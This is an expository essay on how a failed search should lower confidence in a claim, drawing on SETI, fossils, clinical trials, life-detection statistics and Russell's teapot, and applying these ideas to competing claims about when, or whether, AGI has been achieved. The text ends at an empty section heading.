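# Weighing the absence of evidence for AGI, and how an open mind differs from belief

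## What absence of evidence, agnosticism and belief mean

In an argument from ignorance, someone concludes that a claim is false because there is a lack of evidence for it. Philosophers since John Locke have treated this as a fallacy and textbooks of informal logic still do, as Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir point out, although researchers in many sciences routinely draw conclusions from negative results. How much a lack of evidence should count is a practical question wherever a claim is hard to test. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across almost all cognitive tasks, is an example. For decades people argued over whether anyone could build such a system, with little direct evidence to go on. Since September 2026 some prominent people in the industry have said that AGI already exists. People can believe such claims, reject them or leave them open, and understanding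 how missing evidence affects a claim's probability helps them choose.

### The hidden premise

Suppose a person has no evidence that it is raining where she is, and concludes that it is not. She also has no evidence of a storm on Jupiter, and concludes by the same form of argument that there is no storm there. Most people would accept the first argument and reject the second.

The two arguments differ in whether an unstated premise is true, namely that she would have evidence of the claim if it were true. She would see and hear rain outside her window, but without a telescope she would not notice a storm on Jupiter. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) describes how the philosopher Douglas Walton analysed such arguments as a deduction: if the claim were true, I would have evidence; I have none; therefore the claim is false. This reasoning is valid, but it is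 only as good as its first premise. That premise is false for the storm on Jupiter, because she would have no evidence even if there were one, so her lack of evidence does not show whether there is a storm.

The history of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" involves the same premise. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces it to geologists of the 1890s who disagreed about how foreign boulders had reached England. Henry Howorth doubted that a glacier had carried some of them, because he could see no terminal moraine, the mass of sediment that builds up at a glacier's front. He proposed that Danish pirates had brought the stones as anchors. Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 that even a missing moraine would not rule out an ice sheet, and he credited the slogan to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell made an exception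 to his own rule when he argued against the theory that the sea had once covered the land. He said the sea would have left traces in innumerable places, but geologists had found hardly any. The exception was reasonable because such a widespread sea should leave many kinds of trace, so where some were missing, others ought to turn up.

### What a failed search does to a credence

Walton's deduction works only if its premise has no exceptions, and most evidence isn't that reliable. For example, rain can fall too softly for anyone indoors to hear. Stephens therefore uses probability instead of deduction, which requires three terms.

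The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses "credence" to mean a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. A prior is a person's credence before they take a given observation into account. The likelihood ratio of an observation is the probability of observing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of observing it if the claim is false. The observation should raise the person's credence if the ratio is above 1, lower it if the ratio is below 1, and leave it unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1.

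Write H for the claim, E for a search that finds the evidence, and ¬E for a search that fails to find it. P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. A search either succeeds or fails, so the prior divides into two parts:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(¬E) × P(H | ¬E)

The weights P(E) and P(¬E) add up to 1. The prior is therefore an average of the two credences that the searcher might end up with, and an average lies between the things it averages. If success would put her above her prior, failure must put her below it. Read the Sequences' *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay from a site on rational thinking, rests on this argument. Rearranging the equation gives the amount as well:

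P(H) − P(H | ¬E) = [P(E) ÷ P(¬E)] × [P(H | E) − P(H)]

If finding E would raise the probability of H, the right-hand side is positive. The left-hand side is then positive too, so failing to find E lowers the probability of H.

The essay applies the result to Earl Warren's notorious testimony of February 1942. Warren, then Attorney General of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested to him that a hidden network was waiting to act. Sabotage would surely also have raised his credence in such a network, and he could not coherently let both outcomes raise it. A hidden network might well do nothing for months, but the absence of sabotage is even more probable if no network exists.

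Stephens's own illustration is a cabin in the snow. Suppose that a bear visits on one night in five, so that the prior for a visit last night is 0.2. Suppose also that a visit leaves tracks that the owner would find 80% of the time, and that on 5% of nights without a bear she finds marks that she mistakes for bear tracks. Over 1,000 nights on which she goes out to look, the expected counts are these:

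| | Tracks found | No tracks found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear visited | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No bear visited | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A bear has visited on 160 of the 200 mornings when she finds tracks, so finding them should raise her credence from 0.2 to 0.8. On the 800 mornings when she finds none, a bear has visited 40 times, so her credence should drop to 0.05. The likelihood ratio of the failed search is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by that ratio gives odds of 1 to 19, which is again a credence of 0.05. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two credences average to the prior, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2.

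### Three conditions, and the case where nobody looked

Stephens states three conditions under which absence of evidence is evidence of absence. He calls the first uncertainty: the searcher's prior must be below 1, because someone already certain of a claim has no reason to look for evidence. (It must also be above 0, or it has no room to fall.)

The second condition, genuine evidence, matters most. The evidence must be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. If bears somehow visited more often on nights when they left no tracks, an unmarked snowfield would be no reason to think bears had stayed away.

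The third condition is total evidence, which requires the searcher to count everything relevant that she knows. Stephens shows why with the example of a friend staying at the cabin who likes to cover up bear tracks. Clean snow is then equally probable whether or not a bear visited, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her credence stays at 0.2. Bear tracks in general are still evidence of bears, but once she takes the friend into account, the second condition fails for this particular search.

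The result also fails if nobody looks. An owner who stays in bed will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, so she learns nothing from not seeing any. Stephens gives the example of a drug that no one has investigated for harmful side effects, where the lack of reported harm is not even slight evidence of safety. He therefore reserves "absence of evidence" for cases in which someone searched and found nothing. This distinction matters in arguments about untested technology, but people blur it in everyday reasoning. Eva and Hartmann give familiar examples, such as a person who leaves a fan on overnight because she knows of no good reason to think it dangerous. They observe that standard Bayesian theory has no canonical procedure for updating on a mere lack of relevant evidence.

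Where the conditions hold, the theorem determines the direction of the change but not its size. Suppose wind fills in nearly every track, so the owner finds marks on 6% of mornings after a visit and on 5% of other mornings. A failed search still lowers her credence, but only from 0.2 to about 0.198. How much a failed search should change anyone's credence depends on how likely it was to succeed if the claim were true. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence is the standard case for working this out. Such small effects may account for part of the slogan's appeal. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook examples of the fallacy are weak arguments rather than unsound ones.

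Stephens adds that a lower credence doesn't settle whether to believe a claim, since the searcher may hold plenty of other evidence for or against it. He also agrees with the slogan's defenders that nobody can deduce that a claim is false from the fact that no one has shown it to be true. The astronomer Carl Sagan was right to use the slogan against that inference. The slogan is wrong only when people take it to mean that a failed search should leave their confidence unchanged.

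### Belief, disbelief and suspended judgement

Ordinary speech sorts people into believers, disbelievers and agnostics, although credences, or levels of confidence, come in degrees. Believing a claim means holding that it is true, and disbelieving it means holding that it is false. Being agnostic about a claim, or suspending judgement on it, means having considered it without believing or disbelieving it. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, distinguishes agnosticism from never having thought about a question. Cavemen, for example, had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they were not agnostic about it. She also allows that agnostics may favour one side, as long as they have not decided which side is true. Philosophers disagree about what else suspending judgement involves, as arguments over Russell's teapot illustrate.

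How high a credence must be to count as belief is a separate question, which many Bayesians regard as secondary or would drop altogether, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person with an open mind about AGI, in the sense used below, treats it as a live possibility and can say what evidence would raise or lower her credence, but does not assert, as a positive believer does, that someone will build it. The terms "credence" and "belief" are both useful here because these two people might report similar credences and still differ in what they are willing to assert.

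### Four claims about AGI

"AGI" has several definitions, and a claim about it can be true under one and false under another. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and depth of its mental skills, and they test for it with the batteries that psychologists use on people. OpenAI has defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that Asharq Al-Awsat's *جنسن هوانغ* cites in its coverage of the September claims. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the usual definitions because human cognition, it argues, is not general in any meaningful way, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

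Whether AGI has been achieved can depend on how it is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the systems researchers tested in 2025 did not meet the standard of a well-educated adult, because they scored badly on basics such as storing long-term memories, despite scoring very well on knowledge. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, used a much less demanding definition when he told an interviewer earlier in 2026 that AGI had been achieved. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero.

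Even when the definition is fixed, people who say they "believe in AGI" may be making any of four claims. The in-principle claim is that AGI is physically possible. The eventual claim is that someone will build it, with no date given. A dated claim is that someone will build AGI, under a stated definition, by a stated date. The arrival claim is that AGI already exists.

If AGI exists now (the arrival claim), then someone will have built it by any future deadline (a dated claim). If someone builds it by a deadline, then someone builds it at some time (the eventual claim), and if someone builds it at some time, it must be physically possible (the in-principle claim). A coherent person therefore gives each claim in this sequence at least as much credence as the one before it. These implications do not hold in reverse. For example, a strong argument that AGI is possible does not establish that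 anyone will build it this decade, or ever.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has made two of these claims at different times. R&D World reports that before the company released its GPT-6 Astra model, he put progress towards AGI at 70 to 80% and called it "extremely clear" that AGI would come within the next couple of years. He was making a dated claim and still treating the arrival claim as false. After the release in September he made the arrival claim, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

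A person can also take a different attitude to each claim about AGI. Imagine a neuroscientist who thinks that the brain is a physical system and that engineers could in principle build something with the same abilities. She believes this in-principle claim with a credence of 0.97, and leans towards the eventual claim with a credence of 0.85. She has read the arguments about whether anyone will build AGI by 2035 and cannot decide, so she suspends judgement, with a credence near 0.5. She disbelieves the arrival claim, with a credence of 0.05. Now suppose that the most capable current system fails a demanding test, one that an AGI would fail only 10% of the time and that anything less would always fail. Her credence in the arrival claim should drop from 0.05 to about 0.005. Her credence in the in-principle claim should barely change, from 0.97 to about 0.969, because she expected today's systems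 to fail whether or not AGI is possible.

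## The search for extraterrestrial intelligence and how much a failed search shows

In 1959, Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed searching for radio signals from other civilisations. Frank Drake began the search the following year, and astronomers have found no such signals since. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) cites authors who take this as a reason to stop looking, to change methods or to rethink the basic assumptions of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Whether any of them is right depends on how thorough the searches have been.

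### What astronomers have ruled out

Most radio searches look for narrowband signals, which occupy a tiny range of frequencies, because natural sources emit over a wider range. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) describes observations with the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope covering more than 70,000 stars. The software flagged about 100 million candidate signals, and every one came from human technology. It automatically discards signals that arrive from more than one direction and signals whose frequency does not drift. A signal from another planet would drift because its transmitter would be accelerating relative to the telescope. These filters removed 99.5% of the candidates, and people ruled out the rest by eye.

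Margot uses this failure to set an upper limit on how common transmitters are. Let f be the fraction of stars with a transmitter that the search could detect, η the chance that the software recognises a detectable signal, and D the share of the time that the transmitter points at Earth. The chance that n observations all miss is (1 − fηD)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%. With η at 94% and D at 1, fewer than about one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light years has such a transmitter. If transmitters pointed at Earth only 1% of the time, the limit would be a hundred times weaker, or about one star in 160. The limit applies only to transmitters with over 2,000 times the effective power of the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico.

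*The FAST-SETI Milky Way Globular Cluster Survey I* (2025) reports another null result, from five dense clusters containing several hundred thousand stars. Both results are good evidence of absence, but only for bright beacons that were on and pointing at Earth while the telescopes were observing.

### How much of the haystack is left

Wright and colleagues estimated what fraction of the possible search astronomers had completed by 2018. They treated the search space as a "cosmic haystack" with eight dimensions: three for the transmitter's position, and one each for the telescope's sensitivity and the signal's central frequency, bandwidth, repetition rate and polarisation. They integrated over the ranges each survey had covered to get a volume, then divided it by the volume of the whole haystack.

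"How Much SETI Has Been Done? Finding Needles in the n-Dimensional Cosmic Haystack" (2018) estimates how much of the search space for radio signals astronomers have covered. The estimate depends on the boundaries chosen for that space, and the paper acknowledges that some of them are arbitrary. The space includes the whole sky out to about 33,000 light years, frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz, bandwidths up to 20 megahertz, signals that repeat at least once a year, and transmitters at least as powerful as Arecibo's. The Breakthrough Listen project's survey of 692 nearby stars covered 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ of it, and all the surveys counted in the paper add up to 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁸. As a share of the Earth's oceans, that total would be about 8,000 litres, somewhere between a large hot tub and a small swimming pool.

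The fraction searched depends on how the haystack is bounded. In 2010 Jill Tarter and colleagues estimated that between 5 × 10⁻²⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of a nine-dimensional haystack had been searched, according to *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019). The range reflects different assumptions about how long a transmitter lasts, from a hundred years to three billion.

One later survey covered more than the whole 2018 total. Tremblay and Tingay (2020), in *A SETI Survey of the Vela Region using the Murchison Widefield Array*, observed a field with over 10 million catalogued stars for 17 hours and found no unknown signals. By the 2018 measure, they searched about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the haystack, or some 270,000 litres of ocean. For most of those stars, though, they could have detected only transmitters much more powerful than Arecibo's. The campaign described in *A Large-Scale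 Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) would add much less, between 5.1 × 10⁻²¹ and 3.1 × 10⁻²⁰, or at most about 40 litres.

None of these fractions is the probability that a search would have succeeded. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) points out that the measure ignores where signals are likely to be, and much of the haystack may have no chance of containing one. The probability also depends on how many signals there are. A hot tub of seawater would probably contain a fish if fish were common enough, so finding none would be evidence against very crowded oceans. The radio searches cannot yet rule out even some very crowded skies. Wright and colleagues calculate that the Breakthrough Listen survey would have missed a network of megawatt beacons spaced about one light year apart, which is less than a quarter of the distance from the Sun to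 the nearest star.

Wright and colleagues think even weak limits are worth having. When physicists first reported an upper limit on the flux of neutrinos from the sun, it was much higher than the flux they expected. A reviewer compared them to someone who reaches for the moon from a mountaintop and concludes that it is more than eight feet away. Wright and colleagues reply that prehistoric people probably did try this, and learned something from it.

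### From a failed search to a credence

To see how much a failure should count, consider the claim that a detectable signal is reaching Earth. An astronomer gives it a prior of 0.5, and her search never raises a false alarm. If there is a signal, she will find it with probability d. If there is none, she is certain to find nothing, so the likelihood ratio of a failed search is 1 − d. Her credence after failing is:

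0.5 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.5 × (1 − d) + 0.5] = (1 − d) ÷ (2 − d)

A failed search that had a 90% chance of finding the signal lowers her credence to 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.09. One that had a 1% chance lowers it only to 0.99 ÷ 1.99, or about 0.4975.

Software alone can make almost as big a difference. Margot reports a test in which his group created 10,000 artificial signals and their software recovered 94% of them. When they simulated a widely used method that averages successive spectra together, it recovered only 5.7% of the signals whose frequency drifted fastest. If the rest of the search were perfect, the four cases would compare like this:

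| Chance of finding the signal | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Credence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.06 | 0.057 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| 5.7% | 0.943 | 0.485 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.4975 |

Failed searches that are each weak evidence can add up if they are independent. If 230 independent searches each have a 1% chance of detecting a signal if one exists, and all of them fail, the combined likelihood ratio is 0.99²³⁰, or about 0.1. Together they are as much evidence as one failed search with a 90% chance of detection. If all 230 share a fault, such as listening at the wrong frequencies, repeating the search adds very little evidence.

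These credences are about a signal, and a civilisation might exist without sending one. Suppose the astronomer also has a prior of 0.5 that other civilisations exist, and thinks that if they do, there is a 10% chance of a detectable signal. Her best search has a 90% chance of finding a signal if there is one, so it would succeed only 9% of the time if civilisations exist. Its failure should lower her credence in them from 0.5 to about 0.48.

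### Missing fossils

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, studied a similar chain in the fossil record, and Strevens (2008) sets out its steps in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a commentary on Sober's work. To find out whether two species have a common ancestor, biologists send an expedition to dig for fossils of a form intermediate between them. The expedition will succeed only if the intermediate form existed, a specimen fossilised, and the diggers find it.

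This example uses invented numbers to show how the chain works. It assumes that an intermediate form certainly existed if the species have a common ancestor, and that there is a 10% chance that one existed if they do not. If the form existed, there is a 1% chance that it left a fossil that the expedition finds. The probability of a find is then 0.01 with a common ancestor and 0.001 without one, a likelihood ratio of 10. The ratio for a failure is 0.99 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.991. The second row of the table changes only the 1% chance, raising it to 90%. Both rows use a prior of 0.5 for common ancestry.

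| Chance of a find if the form existed | Ratio of a find | Credence after a find | Ratio of a failure | Credence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.91 | 0.991 | 0.498 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.91 | 0.110 | 0.099 |

A find counts equally in both rows. Once the form has existed, its chances of fossilising and of turning up in a dig are the same whatever its ancestry, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other. They do not cancel for a failure, because a poor fossil record gives the expedition a good excuse for finding nothing under either hypothesis. This is why a find can count heavily in a field where failures count for almost nothing. (The cancelling is a simplification, since common ancestry might also lead biologists to expect more individuals of the intermediate form, and so more fossils.)

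Brewer reports that Sober concluded the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false but often harmless, because people tend to treat a very small difference as no difference. Biologists had found no coelacanth fossils from after the Cretaceous period, so they long believed the fish had died out then. In 1938 someone caught a live one off South Africa.

### Trials that were too small

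Medical researchers make a similar mistake when they call a trial "negative" because it found no statistically significant difference between treatments. Altman and Bland (1995) argue in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* that such trials are usually too small, and so have too little statistical power, to detect a difference that would matter to patients. One review of 71 trials without a significant result found that only 30% had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

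Altman and Bland's main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if a worthwhile difference existed and, by the usual convention, about the same chance if there was no difference. The likelihood ratio of a non-significant result was therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, so the result should not have changed doctors' credence that a worthwhile difference existed. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

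Reporting only that a result was "not significant" leaves out much of what a trial measures. Altman and Bland therefore recommend looking at the confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data. Margot's upper limit on transmitters is useful for the same reason. Counting failures can be badly misleading. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant effect, but the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

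### Two objections

Strevens accepts the mathematics but argues that the slogan is true if it means that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. He calls evidence objective to the extent that scientists agree on the likelihoods, or at least on their ratio. They can agree that a failed dig counts against an intermediate form having existed, but not by how much, because the chance of finding a fossil depends on the animal's habitat, habits and predators, and on much else that they would have to guess. Strevens argues that without an amount, they cannot tell whether the form probably never existed or whether they have not looked nearly hard enough. He concludes that a failed dig gives them some reason to doubt the form's existence, but not scientific evidence against it.

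A serious problem for anyone drawing conclusions about alien civilisations is that the significance of a failed search depends on how likely they were to send a detectable signal. Suppose two astronomers each have a credence of 0.5 that such civilisations exist, and a flawless search finds no signal. If one thought that existing civilisations had a 50% chance of sending a detectable signal, she should lower her credence to 0.33. If her colleague put the chance at 0.1%, he should lower his only to 0.49975. The search cannot show which estimate is right. The problem is much less serious for claims about transmitters of a given power, because Margot's group measured how often their software succeeds. Strevens allows that objectivity comes in degrees, and tests like theirs increase it. Someone deciding whether to pay for another telescope also needs a credence now, and she should not ignore a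 failed search just because experts disagree about how much it counts.

Brewer thinks that the probabilistic account gives missing evidence too little weight. His example is the debate over when plate tectonics began. Many geologists think that blueschist and certain other rocks form only where plates move. With a few exceptions, these rocks appear only in the last billion years or so of the record, and the geologist Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics began then. Brewer doubts that anyone can strongly expect to find traces from so long ago, so on the probabilistic account their absence should hardly matter. He argues that geologists should still treat it as evidence of absence, because this gives them a framework for investigating related questions, such as whether erosion destroyed the older rocks or whether a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster.

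Brewer gives a good reason to investigate why the rocks are missing, but this is not a reason to think that plates did not move. Stern tries to provide one. He argues that erosion should affect different kinds of rock differently, yet their frequencies rise and fall together, so erosion cannot have erased most of the record. He also argues that rocks from before and after one of the gaps have survived, so rocks from within it should have survived too. With both arguments, Stern is trying to show that geologists would probably have found the traces if plates had been moving, as the probabilistic account requires. If he succeeds, the absence is strong evidence that plates did not move; otherwise it is weak evidence, though still worth investigating.

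### When a find may be a false alarm

An apparent detection is strong evidence only if false positives are rare, and nobody knows how rare they are in searches for life. Scientists have repeatedly proposed signs of life and later discovered that nonliving processes can produce them. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, gives the example of phosphine gas on Venus. In 2020 researchers described phosphine as having no known false positives on rocky planets, but others have since identified several ways it could form without life.

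Kipping's calculation assumes that astronomers do not know how common such confounders are. A survey looks for some sign of life on N planets. Life produces the sign on an unknown fraction f of them, and each planet also has an unknown probability C of showing the sign for some other reason. The probability that a planet tests positive for either reason is 1 − (1 − f)(1 − C). Kipping assumes perfect instruments and starts with "agnostic" priors, which treat every value of f and of C from 0 to 1 as equally probable. He compares the hypothesis that f is above 0 with the hypothesis that it is exactly 0 using a Bayes factor, a ratio of likelihoods averaged over the unknown rates, and counts a factor above 10 as strong evidence.

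If all N planets test positive, the Bayes factor in favour of life is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1). This sum grows so slowly that astronomers would need at least 12,366 planets, all positive, for strong evidence. The Habitable Worlds Observatory, a proposed space telescope, might survey about 25, and 25 positives would give a factor of only 3.9. The evidence is weak because a confounder rate near 1 would explain an unbroken run of positives just as well as abundant life would. With two other spread-out priors, astronomers would need about 44 trillion and 67 trillion planets.

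If none of the N planets tests positive, the Bayes factor against life is N + 1, so testing nine planets is enough for strong evidence against it. With these priors, a failed search is therefore much stronger evidence than a detection, the reverse of the fossil case.

However, the priors are less neutral than the word "agnostic" suggests. If life produces the sign anywhere in the sample, the uniform prior gives a 99% probability that it does so on more than one planet in a hundred. That assumption would make nine blank planets surprising, but an astronomer could suspend judgement about life elsewhere without accepting it. Kipping raises a related concern, that only about 0.14% of the 25-planet surveys he simulated using uniform priors had no positives. With a prior that makes every number of positives equally probable, astronomers would need 99 blank planets for strong evidence against life.

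They could also assume a ceiling on how common confounders are. If C cannot exceed 0.9, 14 positives out of 14 would be strong evidence for life. With a ceiling of 0.99 they would need 83, and with 0.999 they would need 461. Kipping doubts that anyone could justify choosing one of these ceilings over another.

His remedy is to compare two groups of planets. If confounders are equally common in both groups, a large difference in the number of positives suggests that life is present in at least one. Two groups of 12 planets have 13 × 13 = 169 possible pairs of results, and 40 of these (24%) would be strong evidence for life. This doesn't mean a 24% chance of success, since some results are more probable than others. With 76 planets or more, most of the possible results would be strong evidence for life.

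Astronomers can use this method without knowing how common confounders are, but it works only if the two groups have different rates of life and the same rate of confounders. Kipping points out that planets outside the habitable zone, where temperatures do not suit liquid water, may not suit this comparison because their chemistry would also differ, and so might their rate of confounders.

### Sagan's answer

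Brewer notes that Carl Sagan and Ann Druyan popularised the slogan in 1995 by including it in a list of fallacies. In Sagan's book *The Demon-Haunted World*, it appears under the appeal to ignorance, or argument from ignorance. Under the same heading, Sagan includes the reverse mistake, such as concluding that UFOs are visiting Earth because nobody has shown that they are not.

Sagan also describes in the book how he answered people who asked whether he believed in extraterrestrial intelligence. He would go through the arguments for it and say he would be astonished if it did not exist, but that there was no compelling evidence yet. He thought it very likely but still declined to assert it. When people pressed him for his gut feeling, he said he tried not to think with his gut, and that it was all right to reserve judgement until the evidence was in.

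## Russell's teapot and the difference between disbelief, agnosticism and belief

Every search described so far had some chance of success. In 1952 the philosopher Bertrand Russell described a teapot that no search could find, yet almost everyone who hears of it disbelieves in it.

In *Is There a God?*, an article that the magazine *Illustrated* commissioned but never printed, Russell (1952) imagines claiming that a china teapot orbits the sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this if he added that the teapot was too small for even the most powerful telescopes to show. But if he then said that nobody should doubt the teapot because nobody could disprove it, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense. He adds that if ancient books described the teapot and schools taught children about it, people would regard anyone who doubted it as eccentric.

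Russell was answering people who thought sceptics had to disprove religious doctrines. He thought believers had to prove them, and that nobody should believe a claim merely because no one can disprove it. This also applies to claims that are not improbable. Suppose someone tosses a coin into a deep well. Nobody can check how it landed, and nobody should believe or disbelieve that it landed heads.

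Russell later made the stronger claim that nobody thinks the teapot likely enough to matter in practice, and that he considered the Christian God just as unlikely. The passage is from the 1969 book *Dear Bertrand Russell* and is reproduced in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*. Disbelieving in the teapot, rather than merely not believing in it, requires this claim about probability. Russell had been more careful about some other religious ideas in 1952, when he said there was no evidence that the universe has a purpose but would not assert dogmatically that it has none.

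A telescope would show nothing whether or not Russell's teapot exists, so a failed search doesn't change an astronomer's credence that it does. If she is nearly certain afterward that there is no teapot, she must have been nearly certain before she looked, so her disbelief comes entirely from her prior.

### When a claim deserves a low prior

Russell's teapot has a low prior probability, but not because nobody can test for it. Nobody can test the claim that there is no such teapot either, and a person's credences in the two claims must add up to 1, so being untestable cannot lower both.

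The prior is low because potters make teapots on Earth, and in 1952 nobody had put anything into orbit, so there was no known way for a teapot to get there. If Russell had chosen a pebble, telescopes could not have detected it either, but astronomers know that enormous numbers of small rocks orbit the sun, so a reasonable person would be nearly certain that the pebble exists.

A claim's prior also depends on how much it asserts, since a more detailed claim can be wrong in more ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017) calls the teapot a bad analogy for God and argues from detail instead. It compares two broad hypotheses: that the physical world came first and produced minds, and that something mental came first and produced the physical world. Neither is more detailed, so they should have similar priors. Traditional Western theism is a much more detailed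 version of the second hypothesis, because it requires a single mind that is all-powerful, all-knowing, eternal and morally perfect.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of those five additions has an even chance of being true, given the ones before it. The prior for this God is then 1/32 of the prior for the broad hypothesis. The two broad hypotheses are equally probable and cannot both be true, so neither can have a prior above 0.5, and the prior for this God is at most 1/64, or about 0.016. If the total evidence favours neither side, the credence stays at that level. An atheist who accepts these premises can disbelieve in this God without any evidence against God's existence. A theist can reply that the evidence does favour God, or that a prior depends on more than the amount of detail.

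This argument is much weaker against a vague claim. The philosopher Robin Le Poidevin considers a broader kind of theism, in which some being intentionally caused the universe and is the source of love and moral knowledge. He argues that nobody can show whether this claim is more or less specific than its denial, and that the evidence is ambiguous. He concludes that nobody knows whether it is true.

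The claim that AGI will be built by a given date asserts more than the claim that it will be built eventually, so it should start with a lower prior. The claim that nobody will ever build AGI also asserts a lot, because it covers every method anyone might try and every century to come. Background knowledge gives eventual AGI more support than it gives Russell's teapot. Human brains are physical systems with general intelligence, so at least one kind of physical process can produce it, although this doesn't show that engineers will find another.

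### Who has to give reasons

People who cannot agree on a prior sometimes argue about which side has the burden of proof. The biologist T. H. Huxley coined the word "agnostic" in the nineteenth century for people who, like him, admitted they were ignorant of matters on which theologians and metaphysicians were confident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his principle was roughly that it is wrong to say one knows or believes a claim without logically satisfactory evidence. He thought neither believers in God nor disbelievers had such evidence, so both should suspend judgement.

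Under Huxley's principle, both sides must give reasons. Flew (1972), in *The Presumption of Atheism*, puts the burden of proof on believers alone. He unusually uses "atheist" for anyone who is not a theist, and calls this position negative atheism to distinguish it from positive atheism, the denial that God exists. He argues that debate should begin from negative atheism, just as a criminal trial begins by presuming the defendant innocent. The court has not concluded that the defendant is innocent, and the prosecution can still prove him guilty. A conviction would not show that the court should have presumed guilt at the start.

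Flew defends his presumption of atheism as a policy, which people should judge by whether it serves their aims. A court that cared more about convicting the guilty than about sparing the innocent would sensibly presume guilt. People who argue about God's existence presumably want to know whether God exists, and knowledge requires good grounds, not a lucky guess. Anyone who asserts that God exists must therefore provide grounds, and until they do, the only reasonable positions are negative atheism and agnosticism. Flew applies the same rule to someone who says only that God probably exists.

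He also asks believers, before they give any reasons, to explain what they mean by "God" in a way that something could possibly fit. He thinks people arguing about the Loch Ness monster have more or less done this already. People often argue about AGI without giving such an explanation.

The philosopher John Hick objected that a religious person with vivid and persistent experiences of God is rational to believe in him without inferring his existence from anything. Flew replied with the example of a general whose normally reliable intelligence staff are sure that enemy tanks are in a town. The general is reasonable to believe them, even if the tanks have left. But a belief can be reasonable for one person to hold without being well founded. An engineer who has seen unpublished results might be reasonable in believing that AGI is close, while people who have not seen them still have no grounds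 to agree with her.

Negative atheism is useful as a starting point for debate, but it describes people's attitudes poorly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it includes both people who have never thought about God and people who have thought about him at length and found the evidence insufficient. It even includes people who think God probably exists but do not believe that he does.

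Norwood Russell Hanson and Michael Scriven, two philosophers writing in the 1960s, went further than Flew. They held that people should disbelieve in something, rather than suspend judgement, when they have no good reason to think it exists. On this view, agnostics about God demand a disproof that they would never demand for Santa Claus.

The rule that a lack of grounds for a claim is a good reason to disbelieve it doesn't hold for every kind of claim. Someone with no grounds for thinking that a coin will land heads has no reason to think that it won't. Robert McLaughlin (1984) discussed a version of the rule that covers only claims that something exists. Thomas Morris replied the following year that not everything that exists would leave us evidence. Intelligent life in a distant galaxy, for example, could exist without leaving us any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore considers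 a narrower rule, on which a lack of grounds is a good reason for disbelief when people would expect to have grounds if the claim were true. That condition is the hidden premise that Walton identified in arguments from ignorance.

The narrower rule is sound, but it no longer covers the teapot, since nobody would expect to have evidence of the teapot even if it existed. Hanson and Scriven are right that people should disbelieve in both the teapot and Santa Claus, but for different reasons. If Santa Claus existed, parents would find presents that none of them had bought, so the lack of such presents is evidence against him. The reason to disbelieve in the teapot is its low prior. Someone who disbelieves in AGI because "there is no evidence" for it should be able to say whether she means that AGI has a low prior or that evidence of it should have appeared by now.

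### Is AGI an extraordinary claim?

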